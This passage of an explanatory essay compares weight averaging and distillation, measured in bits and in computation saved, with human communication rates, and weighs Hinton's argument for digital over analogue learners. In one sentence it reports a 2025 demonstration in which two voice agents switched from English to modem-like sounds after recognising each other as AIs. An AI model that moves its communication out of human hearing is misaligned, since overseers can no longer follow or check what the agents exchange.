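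The best recent comparisons come from companies that train several specialists from one model and then want to combine their skills in a single model. *Rethinking Self-Distillation for Multi-Teacher Capability Merging* (Xie, Friedman and colleagues, 2026) compared weight merging with four kinds of distillation on models of 1.7 to 8 billion weights. One set of specialists covered mathematics, instruction following and agent tasks, and another covered three kinds of agent task. With Qwen3-8B, the best merging methods recovered about 99 per cent of the specialists' gains on both sets, roughly as much as distillation did. Merging worked less well with smaller models and with specialists whose skills overlapped.

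Merging took minutes on an ordinary processor, apart from the tests needed to choose its settings. The distillation method that used the most GPU time had the student generate its own text while the specialists scored each token. It took 15 to 23 times as much GPU time as training on the specialists' written answers, for nearly the same accuracy. A student trained only on the tokens the specialists chose did about as well as one trained on soft targets, which include the probability of every token, although the nominal size of its targets was more than 100,000 times smaller.

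Specialists trained for much longer are harder to combine. In *Branch and Consolidate*, Liang, Qu and colleagues (2026) worked with six specialists built from a 35-billion-weight model at Kuaishou, a Chinese video company.

| Method | Share of the specialists' gain recovered |
|---|---|
| Plain average of the weights | 24% |
| Best merging method | 42% |
| Hard targets on text the specialists wrote | 11% |
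| Soft targets on text the specialists wrote | 24% |
| Soft targets on text the student wrote | 30% |
| Average first, then an improved form of distillation | 97% |

These percentages magnify small differences. The specialists' whole advantage was 3.6 points out of 100, so the best merging method beat the plain average by only about 0.7 points. Tuning may also explain some of the disagreement with Xie and colleagues, who found that the learning rate alone could change a distilled student's score by up to 11 points. But the specialists in Xie and colleagues' experiments had learned only by reinforcement learning, which tends to keep models close to their starting point, whereas the Kuaishou specialists had first gone through extensive supervised training.

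The last row combines the two methods. Averaging the weights brought the student's likely next tokens closer to those of each specialist, which made it easier for the student to learn from them. *No Pain, More Gain* (2026) reports a similar result for a model with 4 billion weights. Distillation recovered 87 per cent of the specialists' gains when it started from merged weights, compared with 59 per cent when it started from ordinary fine-tuning.

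Developers don't always use all the information a teacher can provide. *Motif 3* (2026) distilled seven specialists into one model. Its software could pass on full probability distributions, but the developers chose to pass on a single number per token, the log-probability that the specialist gave to the token the student had just written. At 16 bits, that is slightly less than the ceiling for a hard target.

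### Bits as a cost and as a benefit

The engineers in these studies want to send as few bits as possible. Jeong and colleagues say their method needs about 26 times less communication than averaging, even counting the downloaded program. Hinton, in his lectures, counts the same bits as a benefit, and by his measure the devices that sent only their average outputs would have shared 12,000 times less knowledge. The experiments support neither the idea that every bit has the same value nor the idea that bits are worthless.

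| Experiment | Bits for averaging ÷ bits for distillation | Averaging | Distillation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sodhani and colleagues, photographs | about 1,000 | 76.1% accuracy | 76.1% accuracy |
| Jeong and colleagues, digits, ten devices | 12,000 | 91% accuracy | 75% accuracy |
| Lin and colleagues, objects, very different data | 1 (per round) | 325 rounds | 39 rounds |

Hinton and his co-authors took the engineers' view themselves in 2018, when they recommended codistillation partly because it needs far less communication than averaging. This is consistent with valuing a fast connection, which is useful to anyone who has something to send. Engineers can also reduce how much they need to send, while people are stuck with the slow connection they have.

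Few of these studies measured how much the receiver learned from each message. They usually report accuracy after a set number of rounds or steps, which mixes the value of the message with the effects of extra computation, extra data and a better-tuned learning rate. To isolate learning per example, a researcher would have to hold those other factors constant and measure how far the receiver's error falls for each example the sender has read. Anil and colleagues came closest, because the amount of text can be calculated from their step counts.

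The experiments were also limited in scale. Jeong's network had 1.2 million weights and ResNet-50 has 25 million. The experiments with billions of weights combined specialist models that were already trained instead of training a model from scratch, so they provide little evidence about which method would be better for pretraining a trillion-weight model. The teachers were all digital networks that could answer millions of questions, often with exact probabilities. None were limited to the speed of human speech, which is the case Hinton has in mind when he compares averaging with a sentence.

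## Comparing the methods in the same units

An averaged update and a teacher's chosen tokens can each carry at most about 17 bits of new information per token of text. The main advantage of averaging is that it saves computation, because a copy can benefit from text that a thousand others have read without processing that text itself.

### From 940 billion to one

For the trillion-weight model, an update takes up 16 trillion bits and an answer takes up 17, a ratio of 940 billion. But the update comes from 16 million tokens of text, while the answer is a single token. The update therefore takes up a million bits per token, which reduces the ratio to 59,000.

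The million bits are the nominal size of an update, while the 17 bits are the most information a token can contain. An update can't hold more new information than the text it was computed from, so its maximum is also 17 bits per token, and the ratio of the two maximums is one.

The two methods can have equal limits and still transfer different amounts. Averaging loses information when the copies' changes cancel, and in distillation, students forget much of what they learn. None of the experiments described so far measured both effects on the same model.

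The two figures also refer to different knowledge, since an update contains only what was learned from the latest batch, while a teacher's answer draws on everything the teacher has learned. A fair comparison would therefore be between averaging and telling the other copies about that batch, by sending them the text or answering questions about it.

### The four methods side by side

The table below assumes that a thousand copies of the illustrative model each read 16,000 tokens between synchronisations. It also assumes that 400-gigabit-per-second links connect the copies, and that each copy can write or learn from 100,000 tokens a second. The bit figures are upper limits on information content. For distillation, a "synchronisation" means 16 million tokens of answers.

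| Method | Bits per example | Bits per synchronisation | Bits per second | Computation for the receiver |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copying the weights | 0.1 to 0.2 | 2 to 3.6 trillion | 50 to 90 billion | Loading the file |
| Averaging | 17 | 272 million | 6.8 million | Learning from 16,000 tokens |
| Sending the text | 17 | 272 million | 1.7 million | Learning from 16 million tokens |
| Distilling, hard targets | 17 | 272 million | 1.7 million | Learning from 16 million tokens |
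| Distilling, shortened soft targets | 288 | 4.6 billion | 29 million | Learning from 16 million tokens |

For copying, an example is one token of the original training text, and the table assumes 15.5 trillion tokens, the number used to train Kimi K2. Copying transfers the fewest bits per example because a model retains only a small part of the information in its training text. It transfers the most bits per second, over a thousand times as many as any other method, because the receiver gets the result of the whole training run.

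The rate for averaging depends on the link. At 400 gigabits per second, the update's 16 trillion bits take 40 seconds to arrive. They contain at most 272 million bits of new information, which is 6.8 million bits a second. A teacher that writes 100,000 tokens a second supplies at most 1.7 million bits a second. The link is therefore 235,000 times faster than the teacher by nominal size, but four times faster by information content.

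That factor of four could easily be larger or smaller. Standard averaging schemes send about twice the size of the update, which would halve the factor. But a trillion-weight model runs on many processors, and engineers can give each its own link, which would raise it. The 288 bits per token that appear to put distillation with soft targets ahead are only the size of the message. The students in Samsung's experiments probably learned much less than that from each token.

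Allowing for predictable text lowers both rates equally. At 2 bits per token, averaging carries 800,000 bits a second and hard targets carry 200,000.

### How fast people can pass on information

Hinton's figure of 10 bits a second for people agrees with the best-known review of the subject. Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, collected nearly a century of measurements of how quickly people perceive, decide and act. They counted only differences that matter to the task, such as which key a typist presses, but not how hard. An advanced typist produces about 10 characters a second, and English contains about one bit per character because much of it is predictable, so the typist's rate is about 10 bits a second. A record-holder who memorised the order of a pack of cards in 12.74 seconds took in 226 bits, or about 18 a second.

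Estimates of how much information speech carries depend on how much context they include. CNRS's *Similar information rates across languages, despite divergent speech rates* describes a study of 17 languages, which carry between 5 and 8 bits per syllable. Multiplying by syllables per second gave nearly the same rate for every language, about 39 bits a second.

Bergey and DeDeo (2024), in *From "um" to "yeah"*, obtained a third of that figure for English conversation. They used a language model to predict each word from the previous 128 tokens and found an average surprisal of 4 bits per word, or 13 bits a second. Context can make a fairly rare word less surprising, as with "protein" in a sentence about eating fish. The estimate could be too high, because listeners can also see gestures, or too low, because the language model may predict words better than a distracted listener does.

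The 13 bits a second is the better figure to compare with a machine's 2 bits per token, because both leave out what the receiver could have predicted from context. At that rate, Hinton's 100-bit sentence takes about eight seconds to say.

Some neuroscientists dispute that the figure of 10 bits a second applies to all human behaviour. Sauerbrei and Pruszynski accept the limit for deliberate thought but not for the unconscious control of movement, according to *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026). Their objection could matter for an apprentice who learns by watching a potter's hands, but it matters less for Hinton's comparison, which is about sentences.

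A more serious problem is that a few bits can have a large effect on a listener who already knows a lot. Jiang (2026), in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, points out that a short sentence can convey rich content because the speaker and listener share a language, a history and a situation. Similarly, when copies of a model share a random-number generator, an 80-bit message containing a seed and a score is enough to change a trillion weights. Counting bits therefore understates the effect of both that message and a good teacher's sentence.

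Even so, machines can share knowledge much faster than people. At 2 bits per token, a teacher that writes 100,000 tokens a second passes on up to 200,000 bits a second, about 15,000 times the rate of conversation. This is ordinary distillation, so much of the gap between machines and people doesn't depend on averaging. Machines also don't have to use human language with one another. Xie and Alanwar describe a 2025 demonstration in which two voice agents switched from English to modem-like sounds after establishing that both were AIs.

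Zheng and Meister calculate that a person who absorbed 10 bits a second nonstop for 100 years would take in less than 4 gigabytes. The machine teacher could send that much in under two days.

Similar arithmetic supports Hinton's claim that chatbots know thousands of times more than any one person. Xie and Alanwar cite estimates that people hear or read between 30 million and 400 million words by the age of 20. At 4 bits per word, that is at most 1.6 billion bits. A trillion weights can store at least 2 trillion bits, or 1,250 times as many. However, people also learn much without words.

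Averaging can widen the gap further if the copies read more between synchronisations. If each of the thousand copies reads 1.6 million tokens in 16 seconds and then spends 40 seconds exchanging updates, each copy receives up to 57 million bits a second at 2 bits per token. This is about four million times the rate of conversation. The "millions of times" in Hinton's Bristol abstract is therefore a reasonable upper estimate if averaging loses little of what the copies learned. "Billions of times" would require hundreds of times more reading per second.

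### The computation that averaging saves

Suppose K copies each learn from D tokens. If they average their updates, each copy processes only its own D tokens. If they instead send one another the text, or teach one another with answers of the same total length, each copy processes K × D tokens. Averaging therefore reduces the work for each copy by a factor of up to K.

Combining the updates takes very little computation, less for each copy than learning from one more token. As a rule of thumb, learning from a token takes about six operations per weight, whereas averaging takes each copy roughly one addition per weight.

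If 10,000 copies split a trillion tokens evenly, each copy processes 100 million. At 100,000 tokens a second per copy, this takes 17 minutes, compared with 116 days for one copy to process the full trillion.

The copies also have to wait for the updates to arrive. If each copy processes r tokens a second and an exchange takes S seconds, averaging is faster than sending the text by a factor of

speed-up = K / (1 + S × r / D)

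For the thousand copies in the table, S is 40 seconds and D is 16,000 tokens, so the speed-up is only 4. There are two ways to improve it:

- The copies can synchronise less often. If each reads 1.6 million tokens between exchanges, the speed-up is 286.
- The copies can compress their updates. At 0.22 bits per weight, as in the training of Covenant-72B, an exchange takes about half a second, and the speed-up is 225 even with 16,000 tokens per copy.

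Compression makes the message 73 times smaller and makes averaging 56 times faster. If the number of bits exchanged measured the benefit, compression would have made averaging worse.

Dilution and saturation reduce the saving further. With a critical batch size of 4 million tokens, 1,000 copies that average after every batch need about 1/200 as many steps as one copy alone, and 10,000 copies still need about 1/245 as many.

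### Whether saved computation is the real advantage

Engineers send two terabytes, even though the text would fit in 34 megabytes, because doing so saves computation. The number of bits can't explain that choice. Saved computation is also a suitable measure of shared learning, because the saving disappears if all the copies read the same text and doesn't double when engineers store each weight in twice as many bits.

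One objection is that digital models could avoid the extra work without averaging. A single copy could process all K × D tokens and then send its finished weights to the others. This would take the same total computation as averaging, but it would last 116 days instead of 17 minutes. Both methods need weights that work on more than one machine, so people can't use either. The objection suggests that the basic advantage is being able to copy weights, and that averaging lets many copies use that advantage while they are still learning.

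The factor of K also assumes that learners must process everything their teachers read, but a good teacher summarises. Suppose each of the 10,000 copies condensed its 100 million tokens into a million tokens of notes. Each copy would then read about 10 billion tokens instead of a trillion, and the advantage of averaging would fall from a factor of 10,000 to about 100. Writing the notes would take computation, and they would leave out detail, though they might lose almost nothing about a discovery that fits in one sentence.

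It is also unclear why every learner needs to know everything. Hospital doctors don't each train in every specialty, because they can consult one another, and AI agents could do the same. Hinton would probably reply that some ideas occur only to a mind that knows both of the things they connect. In the Bartlett interview transcribed by The Singju Post, he described asking GPT-4 why a compost heap is like an atom bomb. It answered that both are chain reactions, on very different scales of time and energy. He expects models to find many analogies that no person has seen, because they have to fit so much knowledge into relatively few connections.

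These objections mean that K is only an upper limit on the saving, and the actual saving is often much smaller. Computation is still a better basis for Hinton's argument than trillions of bits, because the copies do avoid some computation by sharing.

### Learners that cannot average

People and other hardware-bound learners can exchange data and answers, but they can't average or copy their weights. If 10,000 of them each study a different 100 million tokens, each one who wants to learn the whole trillion still has to study all of it or settle for summaries.

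More energy-efficient hardware could make up for some of this. Suppose an analogue device uses a hundredth as much energy per token as a digital one. If all K devices in a group have to learn everything, each analogue device processes K times as much text as a digital copy that averages gradients. The two groups use the same energy when K is 100. With 10,000 devices, the analogue group uses 100 times as much. If each device needs to learn only its own share, the analogue group uses a hundredth as much energy as the digital group at any size.

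Hinton came to his argument through this trade-off. Near the end of his time at Google, he was studying whether large language models could run on analogue hardware to save energy. He told Bartlett that during this work he began to realise how much better digital machines are at sharing information.

### Sharing internal activity

Analogue devices might be able to share more than their answers. Engineers could record some of the internal values a device produces while it works on an input and send them to another device. For a model with an internal vector of 10,000 numbers, this would transfer 160,000 bits per token instead of 17.

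The receiver's units differ from the sender's, so it would need a translation. In the simplest case, each of the receiver's values is a weighted sum of the sender's, and the translation is a 10,000 by 10,000 table of numbers. Each token that both devices process gives 10,000 equations, so 10,000 independent tokens would be enough to work out the table. In November 2026, researchers found that neurons from one language model can work in another after a rotation and scaling, which suggests that such simple translations sometimes exist, at least between digital models.

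Jiang is sceptical about direct transfer between brains, because a pattern of activity from one pianist's brain would help another only if it also suited the second pianist's hands, muscle control, senses and past experience. However, this argument is about physical skills and leaves open whether an interface could transfer purely factual knowledge. Zheng and Meister predict that a direct link between a brain and a computer would still carry only about 10 bits a second, but Jiang considers it an open question whether the brain has a faster internal stream of plans or meanings, because all existing measurements come from outward behaviour.

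These doubts apply less to analogue chips, which have no bodies and can share a layout. But even a perfect translation would not save the computation that averaging saves. The receiver would still have to process each input to learn from the corresponding activity, as a student does with soft targets.

### Reading out analogue weights

Averaging would require access to the weights, and Hinton thinks weights learned on one analogue device are of little use on another.

 

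Ulmann, Bournez and colleagues (2026), in *Analog and hybrid computing in the 21st century*, largely agree about present hardware. Devices vary, and engineers can't set their values exactly, so they can't simply train one set of weights and copy it to every chip. Remedies include calibrating each chip and letting it keep learning after the copy.

An imperfect copy may still be a good starting point for further training. *Assessing the Performance of Analog Training for Transfer Learning* (2025) simulates moving a trained digital model onto analogue hardware by adding random noise to its weights once, then fine-tuning the noisy model. In *Hinton*, the LessWrong forum user the gears to ascension (2023) proposes a similar method for copying between two analogue devices. Engineers would scan the first device, use a trained AI system to convert the scan into settings for the second, and correct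 the remaining differences by distillation. The author accepts that the copy would not be exact, because a model that has come to rely on one device's flaws will behave differently on other hardware. Nobody has tested the proposal on a large model.

Engineers might also determine the weights by measurement, as the student of the three-weight teacher did. If they can feed inputs to a single layer and measure its outputs, they need 10,000 independent measurements to determine the 100 million weights of a layer with 10,000 inputs and 10,000 outputs. A trillion weights in layers of this size would take 100 million measurements, plus repeats to reduce noise. The extra wiring needed to reach each layer would take up space, and one number per connection may not capture everything an analogue device does.

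Copying a finished model this way has to work only once, whereas averaging would require engineers to read and rewrite every weight at each synchronisation. The averaged changes are also tiny. If one copy in a thousand raises a weight by 0.5 and the rest leave it unchanged, the average change is 0.0005. If the hardware can set a weight only to within 0.01, the error can be 20 times the size of the change. The devices could accumulate small changes in digital memory until they were large enough to write, as copies do when they compress their updates, but they would then need a digital number for every analogue weight and would lose some of the savings in energy and space.
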